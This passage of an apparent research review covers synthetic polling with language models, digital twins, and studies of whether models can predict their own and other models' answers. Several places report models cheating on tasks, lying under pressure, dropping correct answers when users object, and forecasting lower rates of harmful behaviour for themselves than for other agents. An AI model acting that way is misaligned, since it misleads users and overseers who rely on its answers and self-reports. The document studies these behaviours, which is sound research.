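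### Party differences that were too small

As in earlier studies, errors were larger within groups than in the national totals. THESEUS had an average error of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. It moved both parties' answers towards 50/50, whereas Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between groups.

This may be because Morris and colleagues estimated the simulated people's party, ideology and vote with separate models, each based on demographics and location. That could produce too many people whose party and vote don't match, such as Republicans who vote for Democrats, and so make the parties look more alike. It fits this explanation that THESEUS did not understate agreement in the same way among Black voters, young people or graduates, since race, age and education came directly from census records.

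The direction of the error depends on the topic as well as the method of simulation. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on questions from ten recent surveys in the United States and Canada, covering topics from health to crime. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Across all the questions, they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

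Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. On average, someone with a reliable national figure would therefore do better to apply it to every group than to use these models' breakdown. The models may still be useful for a new question, because nobody has the survey's average before running it.

### The 2026 Senate elections

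An election produces a vote count that doesn't depend on any pollster's methods. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes predicting such a count from measuring opinion, which is harder to define and observe. Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model to predict an election without talking to anyone, as long as the prediction is accurate.

Verasight compared synthetic polls with polling averages in 14 competitive US Senate races in 2026. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 simulated people from a detailed population table that they had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated how likely each person was to vote for each candidate. The researchers fixed the forecasts five weeks before election day and later scored them against the preliminary results.

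| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error in the margin (points) | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Average error in favour of Republicans (points) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Winners predicted, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

An 8.3-point error in the margin between two candidates is an error of about four points in each candidate's share. Much of it came from favouring Republicans in nearly every race. After subtracting each method's average error in favour of Republicans, the typical errors would be about 6.0 points for the synthetic polls and 5.1 for the polling averages, narrowing the gap from 1.9 points to 0.9. All 14 races took place in the same national political climate, so they are weak evidence of whether synthetic polls usually lean this way. The polling averages were more accurate in this test, but one election can't show how large their advantage usually is.

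Matching the simulated population to the 2024 results may also have contributed to the lean, since it would make a forecast too Republican if voters had since moved towards the Democrats and the model didn't pick up the change. Compared with the CNN Voter Poll, most demographic differences among the simulated voters were in the right direction but too small. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose votes are hard to infer from party or past behaviour.

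Verasight calls elections arguably a best case for synthetic samples, since people write about them constantly and party predicts most votes. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), part of a *PS: Political Science & Politics* collection on forecasting the midterms, tested another way of simulating voters for pre-election polling. It drew on CASM, an approach to survey research that studies how people understand a question, remember relevant information and decide on an answer. Step-by-step reasoning helped THESEUS, which gives some reason to pursue this approach, although a model's written reasoning need not resemble a person's.

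### What vendors sell

Companies that sell simulated respondents have the opposite interest from Verasight. One of them, Aaru, recently reached a valuation of $1 billion, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. Axios used Aaru's findings to report that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. Most readers could have guessed that, so a survey confirming it would reveal little about Aaru's accuracy.

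Some companies may soon have an interest in both polling real people and simulating them. Gallup, which has long polled real people, announced in 2026 that it was researching simulated respondents, and other polling companies have started similar projects or released products.

Some of the method's best-sounding results come from elections that had already happened. Verasight describes a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which a language model's state-by-state forecasts for the 2020 presidential election had a correlation above 0.9 with the results and picked the right electoral college winner. But states vote in much the same way from one presidential election to the next, so copying the 2016 results would also have produced a correlation above 0.9. Correlation also doesn't measure errors that are the same in every state. Giving Republicans six extra points in every state would not change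 a forecast's correlation with the results, but it might make the forecast pick the wrong winner.

A vendor could provide better evidence by publishing forecasts before a survey begins and reporting the average error for every question, including those it forecast badly. For familiar questions such as presidential approval, the forecasts should also be closer to the new survey's results than the most recent real poll was.

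### Digital twins of particular people

Digital twins can help with a poll if their errors for different people cancel out, but some researchers want to predict how a particular person would answer. Twin-2K-500, a public dataset from 2025, lets researchers test such predictions against over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each. In its creators' test, a language model given part of a person's record predicted other answers with about 72% accuracy.

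*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins built from this kind of record in 19 preregistered studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes and included one on whether reminders about accuracy affect how people treat misinformation. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied too little.

The two results are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, 72 of them say yes, and their twins answer as follows.

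| | Twin says yes | Twin says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 65 | 7 | 72 |
| Person says no | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The twins are right about 65 people who said yes and 7 who said no, so their accuracy is 72%, the same as always guessing yes. They identify only a quarter of the people who said no, and the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.20. The twins' answers also vary less than the people's, with 86% yes instead of 72%.

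On a rating scale, accuracy can look even higher if the score gives partial credit for near misses. A twin that always gives a typical answer will rarely be far off, but it won't show which people are more in favour than others. Some of the difference between the two studies may also come from their questions, since the 19 studies tested many new tasks.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* supports the idea that much of a twin's accuracy comes from knowing typical answers. Its twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model without any personal information. So hundreds of earlier answers add some information about a person, but less than one might infer from a score of 72%. The twins also tended to stereotype people and to behave more rationally than people do.

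A correlation of 0.2 also doesn't help a pollster much, because the prediction explains about 4% of the variation in people's answers. By the formula in the previous section, combining such predictions with 1,000 interviews would be about as good as having 1,042 interviews.

A more favourable result has the same weakness as an accuracy score. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But always giving the majority's answer matches more people than a randomly chosen person's answer does, as with the 60/40 group described earlier, so the model can outperform another person without any information about individuals. The study also looked at features of a life such as income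 and longevity, and for several of them the value implied by GPT-5.4's choices was similar to the value implied by people's choices. This is better evidence that the model reflects human preferences on average.

### Rough forecasts for drafting a survey

Defenders of simulated respondents often propose more modest uses than replacing polls. Jacy Anthis, a visiting scholar at Stanford, thinks researchers could use models to test assumptions cheaply, run pilot studies and estimate how many participants they need (Stanford, 2025). The Ash Center adds that a model can answer new questions, supply more data on small groups and explain its simulated answers when asked.

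Researchers drafting a poll could use a forecast like THESEUS's to drop questions on which nearly everyone agrees, because an error of 6.6 points is small enough to distinguish an 80/20 split from a 50/50 one. The error is too large to tell which side leads when the split is 53/47. Researchers can also use a model to find confusing questions or missing answer options, which doesn't require accurate percentages.

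Estimating sample sizes is a much worse use, because it depends directly on how much people's answers vary, and the sample sizes estimated from Bisbee and colleagues' simulated data were far too small. The tests above also found some of the largest errors on new questions and in small groups. A model can easily produce 5,000 answers for a group that is hard to survey, but a large number of answers is not evidence that they are accurate.

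THESEUS has an average error of 6.6 points, the same as a random sample of about 37 people would have for an answer that half the population would choose. Matching its error would take about ten people on the Venezuela question and roughly 360 on Trump's approval.

The savings depend on the price of those interviews. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine learning researcher republished by AM 920 The Answer. Morris and colleagues estimate that the 15,000 interviews behind THESEUS would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's own panel, or about $4.50 each. At that rate, 37 interviews would cost less than $200, though real panels are not perfect random samples and small orders may cost more per person. Researchers can therefore often poll people cheaply to get a rough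 idea of opinion on a new question. The case for a model is stronger when they have hundreds of draft questions, need an answer within minutes or can't reach the people concerned.

### Direct estimates from the newest models

In the archived surveys, post-trained models usually forecast best when researchers asked them directly for a group's percentages. In the tests on new polls, researchers mostly had models simulate individuals instead. THESEUS and the Senate forecasts used probabilities from the model, but for one simulated person at a time, so their errors may come from inaccurate profiles as well as from the model's lack of information about public opinion.

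One version of THESEUS came closer to a direct test. Morris and colleagues had a language model research each question and estimate what percentage of the population would choose each answer. They then shifted the simulated people's answers until the combined result was halfway between the original forecast and this direct estimate. The change improved accuracy, especially on difficult questions about recent events. This is encouraging for stated distributions, but it doesn't show how accurate the direct estimate was by itself. A model that does research may also find a real poll on the question and summarise it instead of making a prediction.

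A proper test would have the newest models predict what percentage of the public and of particular groups will give each answer to contested questions, without access to polls and before any interviews take place. It would compare the models' errors with those of an even split, people's guesses and, where one exists, the latest poll. It should also include countries outside North America, where the archived surveys suggest that models predict less accurately.

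Alongside its Senate forecasts, Verasight generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study before the survey's publication. These questions will extend the test beyond Senate votes, though still with simulated individuals.

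## Experiments in which models predict their own answers

Self-prediction is easier to test in models than in people, who remember their predictions. A model asked the question in a separate conversation has no memory of its prediction.

### The test and its baseline

The researcher shows the model a question and asks it to predict something about its answer. The researcher then asks the question in a separate conversation and compares the answer with the prediction. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company deciding whether to charge customers for software updates, where option A is "Let's do it!" and option B is "This is unnecessary". The model predicts whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option, which is A. If it predicts "yes" and then chooses A when asked directly, the prediction is correct.

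Binder and colleagues asked models to predict a property of their answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and just answer the question. They also didn't let the models reason in writing before predicting, since a model could then write out its answer first and determine the property from it.

A model may score high at predicting its own answers to yes-or-no questions only because it always answers in the same way.

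| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered "yes" | 95 | 50 |
| Correct self-predictions | 90 | 70 |
| Correct if the forecast is always "yes" | 95 | 50 |
| Difference | −5 | +20 |

Model A predicts its own answers correctly more often than model B, but a rule that ignores the questions would do even better. Only model B's predictions contain information about individual questions. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each model with a forecaster that always guesses the model's most common answer to that type of question. Zeng, Assis and Wang subtract the score of a similar rule from the model's score and call the difference the model's skill (*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, 2026). In one of their tasks, a model predicts whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer. If edits change the answer only 5% of the time, a model that always predicts "no change"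 scores 0.95 but has a skill of zero.

Beating this baseline doesn't show privileged access, because an outsider who had studied the model's answers might predict them just as well. To test for privileged access, researchers need to compare the model with an outside forecaster that has the same information.

### Two models trained on the same facts

Binder and colleagues trained two models to forecast one model's behaviour, using the same examples for both. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all released by 2024. They recorded a model's answers to questions from six datasets, which included unfinished sentences, sequences of countries and dilemmas about wealth and power. They then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a hypothetical question with a property of the model's actual answer, such as its second character or whether it was wealth-seeking. The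 tests used six other datasets, including animal sequences and dilemmas about short-term gain and self-preservation.

Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 32.6% of the time, about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised this to 49.4%. Some of the improvement may come from fewer refusals, since before training, models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted refusals as errors.

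For the main comparison, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first.

| Model whose answers are predicted | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being the better forecaster. More training data did not eliminate this advantage. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weakest model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

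Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. On this account, a model that reads the hypothetical question works out its likely answer without writing it, then determines the property from that answer. The outside model can only simulate its own answer and adjust it using what it learned in training.

### Calibration, changed behaviour and long answers

If a model simulates itself, its predictions might also reflect how often it would give each answer. The training examples contained only the model's most likely answers, so they gave no direct information about the others. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 new prompts and sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions for each, with the usual randomness. They grouped answers by how often the model gave them and averaged the gaps between actual and predicted frequencies within each group. The table gives these average gaps in percentage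 points. "Ethical stance" is whether the chosen option matches a description such as "wealth-seeking".

| Model and property | Untrained | Trained for cross-prediction | Trained for self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |

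The questions about ethical stance are the most similar to contested questions. Self-prediction training made GPT-4o well calibrated on them but did not improve Llama's calibration. The calibration measure is lenient because it averages over many prompts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

In another experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its answers to many other questions, but the fine-tuning didn't include predictions about its new answers. On questions where its answer had changed, GPT-4o predicted its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7% of the time, so it had not just memorised facts about its earlier self. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5 and Llama.

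In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) offer a simple account of how this could happen. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. When they asked what the first or second word of its response to one of these prompts would be, the model tended to predict the assigned words, although it had never trained on such questions. Training a model to give an answer can apparently also train it to predict that answer, since the prediction question contains the original prompt.

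Binder and colleagues' models were much worse at predicting later parts of their own answers than the beginning. After training, GPT-4o correctly predicted its first word 61.6% of the time, its second 15.1% and its third 8.6%. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply, the main character's name in a story or whether a film review would be favourable. They also failed to predict whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". These failures limit what the experiment implies about opinions, because people who ask a model about a controversy usually get several paragraphs, while the successful predictions concerned a letter, a word or a choice between options.

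### Comparing a model with its near twin

The comparison between GPT-4o and Llama has another weakness. The two models differ in training data, design and behavior, so Llama may predict GPT-4o poorly because its own answers are very different. A model that closely resembled GPT-4o might predict GPT-4o's answers as well as GPT-4o does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and test for the effect in 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some of these models differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

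Their experiments concerned language, where a model's preferences can be measured without asking it anything. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model assigned to two sentences differing in one word, then asked the model which was the better English sentence. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

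A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but after adjustment for similarity, they matched the model's own probabilities no better than those of other models. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included random strings of words, for which no correct answer could make the models agree.

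This is a better control than the one Binder and colleagues used, but Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. Binder and colleagues' untrained models also did poorly, so the two studies largely agree about untrained models but disagree about how to explain the improvement after training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might show an effect that theirs did not.

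Neither team combined the two designs, but doing so would help settle the matter. Researchers could train a model and its near twin on the same facts about the model, then score both on predicting the model's answers to only those questions that the two answer differently. If the model still predicted its own answers better than the twin did, similarity could not explain the advantage. If the twin did equally well, the gap between GPT-4o and Llama would seem to come from how different those two models are.

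### What counts as privileged access

Binder and colleagues say a model has privileged access if it can report a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the same training data, cannot. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard. They require the model's process for learning about itself to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

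They explain the point with an example in which someone takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, that isn't introspection, since anyone could have read it. Similarly, a model that infers something about itself from its own text has no advantage over another reader of the text.

Earlier work by Comşa and Shanahan treated a model's correct report of its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, as a simple form of introspection. In June 2025, Song and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

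The researchers then gave the sentences to outside models, which judged the temperature from the prompt and the text. The models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than the outside models. However, neither did better than chance, so the comparison was a weak test of whether models can judge their own temperature better than outsiders can. Temperature is also an unfavourable test case because it takes effect only after the network has calculated its probabilities, so a model can usually learn the setting only from its prompt or from the words already chosen. The experiment shows that such self-reports can be worthless, but it provides little evidence about whether models can predict their own opinions.

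If a model predicts a one-word answer by working out that answer internally, an outsider can get the same information with about as much computation by asking the question. The prediction could then pass Binder and colleagues' test but fail Song and colleagues' stricter one. A model could more easily pass both by predicting something that takes a lot of computation to observe, such as its behaviour over a long task or across thousands of questions.

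In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts parts of both positions. Lindsey concludes from these studies that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's privileged access to the concepts it has learned. But Lindsey prefers to call this ability self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for reports about a model's current internal state. To count, a report must be accurate and must depend on the state itself, by a route other than the model's written output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state.

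Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. This is evidence that internal states can affect self-reports, but it doesn't show that a model can predict its own answer to an opinion question, such as one about car bans.

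Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt even the narrower conclusion. They added trials that used the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported these as injections too, which suggests they detected something unusual rather than the injection itself. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their internal activity.

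They accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, so they don't dismiss Binder and colleagues' result. But they object to calling it introspection in the strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own internal states as well as use them. For someone who only wants accurate predictions, that distinction matters less than whether the advantage appears in newer models and on other kinds of behaviour.

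### Newer tests of the self-prediction advantage

The advantage has not appeared consistently. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each on claims about how its own answers and the other model's answers would change in counterfactual experiments. For both models, the outside model predicted as well as the model itself. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve self-prediction in three families of open models, but found no consistent sign that the improvement came from privileged access. These results weaken the case for a general ability, although both studies tested different behaviours from those Binder and colleagues tested, and the models in *Would this change your answer?* were much smaller than GPT-4o.

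Naphade and colleagues tested about ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, without fine-tuning them. Across four tasks, such as predicting a particular word of a reply, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But the study did not control for similarity between models, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here as well.

In the largest recent test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), models predicted their own habits instead of single answers. The test used nine evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, separately for each academic subject. Blandfort and Pawar tested six small and mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), with and without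 reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and measured rates, where 0 means the forecast doesn't show where a behaviour is more common.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model on itself, given its measured record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst, given the same record | 0.28 |
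| Model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking a model about itself. The 0.35 correlation for other models' forecasts exaggerates their advantage, because those forecasts were averaged, which removes random errors. In a fairer comparison, which takes each model's forecasts separately, the correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Almost everything the models could predict was therefore common to AI assistants.

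Similar behavior among the models does not fully explain this result. On discrimination and on some tasks with tools, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so each had distinctive behavior to predict. The leading models did not describe themselves significantly better than the smaller ones, though the uncertainty was too large to exclude a small improvement.

Asking a model about itself changed the overall level of its forecast. For harmful behaviours, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

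Blandfort and Pawar think their results may differ from those of Binder and colleagues because the models were predicting a different kind of fact. A model can work out its answer to one prompt while processing that prompt, but no single calculation produces a rate over many situations. The model must already have learned the rate or estimate it from examples. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models got better at predicting the type of behaviour in the training data. But training also changed how the models behaved, so they had partly learned to describe their behaviour before training.

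Training could change a model's behaviour to match its description, as well as changing the description to match the behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count both as ways of making a model consistent. A model might therefore get better at predicting its views because those views had become more predictable. Binder and colleagues checked for this by rebalancing their test questions, and their result held.

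### Predicting how often each answer will appear

Tests in which a model predicts a single answer don't show whether it can predict how often it would give each answer to a contested question. Research on predicting human opinion gives some reason to expect errors, since the percentages a model states for a group often differ from the answers it gives when asked to respond as a member of that group.

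Naphade and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They generated moral dilemmas with two possible actions and kept those on which three language models disagreed. A model answered each dilemma ten times after reasoning in writing, and the distribution of these answers was the prediction target. In separate conversations, it predicted its eventual choice ten times without reasoning. It also answered each dilemma ten times without reasoning, which gave a "gut" distribution for comparison.

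GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned answers than its gut answers were, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to what it would decide after reasoning. But asking for a prediction may just make the model's answers less one-sided. If the model chooses an action 70% of the time after reasoning, a gut distribution of 99/1 has a divergence of 0.78, while an even split has a divergence of only 0.08. A forecaster with no information could therefore improve greatly on the gut answers by predicting an even split. Comparing the model's predictions with an even split would help separate the two explanations.

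The comparison between models also leaves it unclear whether models have privileged access to their own answers on these dilemmas. Models averaged 68.7% when predicting themselves, and the ten models in the results table averaged 62.5% as forecasters. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.3% as a forecaster, so a good general forecaster may do about as well as a model predicting itself.

Zeng and colleagues tested frequencies more directly, though not on opinions, by asking models how often their replies would have a particular feature. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five did. Five samples give a rough estimate, but if the true rate were 92%, a result this low would occur in only about one in 5,000 sets of five. In its explanation, the model mentioned the method it used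 in the other four solutions but treated it as rare.

Models may predict their answer frequencies more easily when training gives them correct information about their current state. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained small models to report facts about their internal calculations, including the entropy of their predictions for the next word. The training program recalculated the correct answers as each model changed, so that they described the current model rather than an earlier version. The models learned to report many of these quantities. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, the entropy of the next word is close to the spread of its answers. It doesn't capture the spread when the model reasons first, because different lines of reasoning can lead to different choices.

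## Experiments in which models predict other models

A model that predicts its own answer may be able to work it out internally, but to predict another model's answer it needs information from elsewhere. Suppose a model has to forecast how a rival company's model's answers would split, over many fresh conversations, on banning private cars from city centres. It could use published facts about the rival, such as who developed it and how well it does on standard tests, or a sample of the rival's answers to other questions. It could also use its own answer as a guess. If researchers can run the rival on their own computers, they can record its internal activity and train a separate program to forecast from that.

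Sample answers from a model can help surprisingly little in predicting its other answers. In the experiment by Binder and colleagues, extra examples eventually stopped improving GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama. Blandfort and Pawar observed each model in newly generated scenarios that resembled their test scenarios. How often a behaviour appeared in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with how often it appeared in the test, compared with 0.53 for other models' average behaviour on the test itself. Other models' answers to the same question can therefore predict a model's answer better than its own answers to similar questions.

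### Using one's own answer as a guess

Similarity between models makes forecasts look more skilful than they are. Suppose two models agree on 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If one forecasts the other by always giving its own answer, it scores 85% without using any information about the other model. A better forecaster might get 80 of those 85 questions right, plus 9 of the 15 on which the models differ. It would score 89%, only four points more, although it can predict many of the differences between the models.

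The same problem affects forecasts of percentages. One remedy is to take the SimBench score and replace the even split with the forecaster's own distribution of answers, $O$:

$$S_{\text{own}}=100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,O)}\right)$$

If the rival supports the car ban in 70% of conversations and the forecaster predicts 75%, the error is 0.05. Guessing 50% would give an error of 0.20, so the ordinary score is 75. The corrected score instead uses the forecaster's own rate of support as the baseline. If that rate is 80%, the baseline error is 0.10 and the corrected score is 50.

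The average of other models' measured rates predicts some of a model's behaviours much better than others. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, this average correlated at 0.89 with a model's rate of cheating on tasks and at 0.67 with how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure. The correlation was 0.31 for discrimination and −0.09 for breaking policy while acting as an agent.

### How alike models' answers are

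*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), the largest count of how often models give the same answer, put 96 uncontroversial requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees, and when models were asked just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". On average, the most common answer to a request made up 63% of the replies. Someone who knew only the most common answers could therefore predict a randomly chosen model's reply about 63% of the time, even with hundreds of valid replies available.

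People also favour certain answers, but the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist, while the fifth generation of Claude models became less so.

Similarity in longer replies is harder to measure. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models give nearly identical answers to open-ended requests. Much of the apparent similarity came from using replies to unrelated prompts as the baseline, since any two replies to the same prompt will have something in common. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but the paper does not settle how much models converge.

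Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared which sentences models and people picked out of a text. The median pair of models had an agreement score of 0.093, compared with 0.040 for two readers. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178, so a model's own choice is becoming a better guess at what other models will choose. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend in mistakes, which were more alike among more capable models.

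Models' political opinions are only partly alike. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) found that all six models it tested leaned left overall but differed significantly on individual issues. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) estimated how strongly each model favours one of two opposing opinions. Models tended to share these leanings, most strongly when they belonged to the same family, as two sizes of Gemma 3 do.

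*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) shows where a model would be wrong to assume that other models share its answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same position on every issue, but no other pair of models did. DeepSeek was the only model that did not agree that China fails to respect minority rights. Knowing that DeepSeek's developer is Chinese might help a forecaster with that question, but it would help less with China's construction of artificial islands, which the model from the French company Mistral also supported. On some issues, several models changed position when the researchers reworded the question, so a forecast that is right for one wording may be wrong for another.

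The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries by making each model choose between two at a time. Parikh describes the models' rankings as nearly identical. Models with similar rankings can still differ in how often they choose the higher-ranked option, since one might choose the higher-ranked country 95% of the time and another 60%.

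### Do models expect others to agree with them?

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested four models for this effect using stories from a 1977 experiment on students. In one story, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three. The participant makes a choice, then estimates what percentage of the general public would agree.

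The models could not follow this procedure exactly, because they nearly always made the same choice. GPT-4, playing 40 different students, chose to write alone all 40 times. The researchers therefore told the model which option it had chosen and asked only for the estimate. GPT-4 estimated public support for a space programme at 60% when told it had voted for the programme, and at 40% when told it had voted against it. The effect is the difference between the two estimates, here 20 points.

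| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B | People (1977) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

The effect was statistically significant in 12 of the 16 tests, but it was usually smaller than in people. It was also easy to change. When the prompt for the supermarket story included an argument against the assigned choice, all four models predicted that the public would side with the argument. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, its effect fell from 20 points to 0.3 for the space programme, but asking it to reason and then reconsider raised the effect from 8.3 points to 24.5 for the supermarket story.

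Since the researchers assigned the choices, the experiment shows that telling a model in the prompt what it chose can change its estimate of public opinion, not that the models projected opinions they already had. The experiment also concerned the public rather than other models. A model that expects other models to agree with it may not be making a mistake, because with no other information it should treat its own answer as evidence about similar systems.

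The models in that experiment date from early 2024 or before, and later evidence is indirect. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) asked models whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers matched about 90% of the time. That could reflect false consensus, but most people do agree with many commonsense statements. Blandfort and Pawar's models, which include some from 2026, predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for other AI agents, even when shown the exact test questions. The gap was then 9 percentage points, compared with 15 without the questions.

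### Predicting whether another model will succeed

Researchers have more often asked models to predict whether another model will get a question right. The pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) gave six models 100 mathematics and logic questions. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted which answers would be correct. The predictors saw each question and a short description of each answering model without its name. After every 25 questions, they learned which of their predictions had been right.

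In half the runs, the forecasters also bet an imaginary currency on each prediction. Their accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right 168 times out of 170, while those backed by 1,000 or fewer were right 74% of the time. Bet size therefore indicated confidence, but the study did not test whether asking for a probability would have worked as well.

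The forecasters' accuracy of about 80% was lower than a simple rule could have achieved without reading the questions. Four of the answering models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 90% to 97% of the questions right, while the other two, Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3 Haiku, got 22% and 38%. Always predicting success for the first four and failure for the last two would have been right 86% of the time. The forecasters didn't know these success rates at the start, but the feedback soon made them clear. With betting, accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, about what the simple rule would achieve. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which particular questions another model will get wrong.

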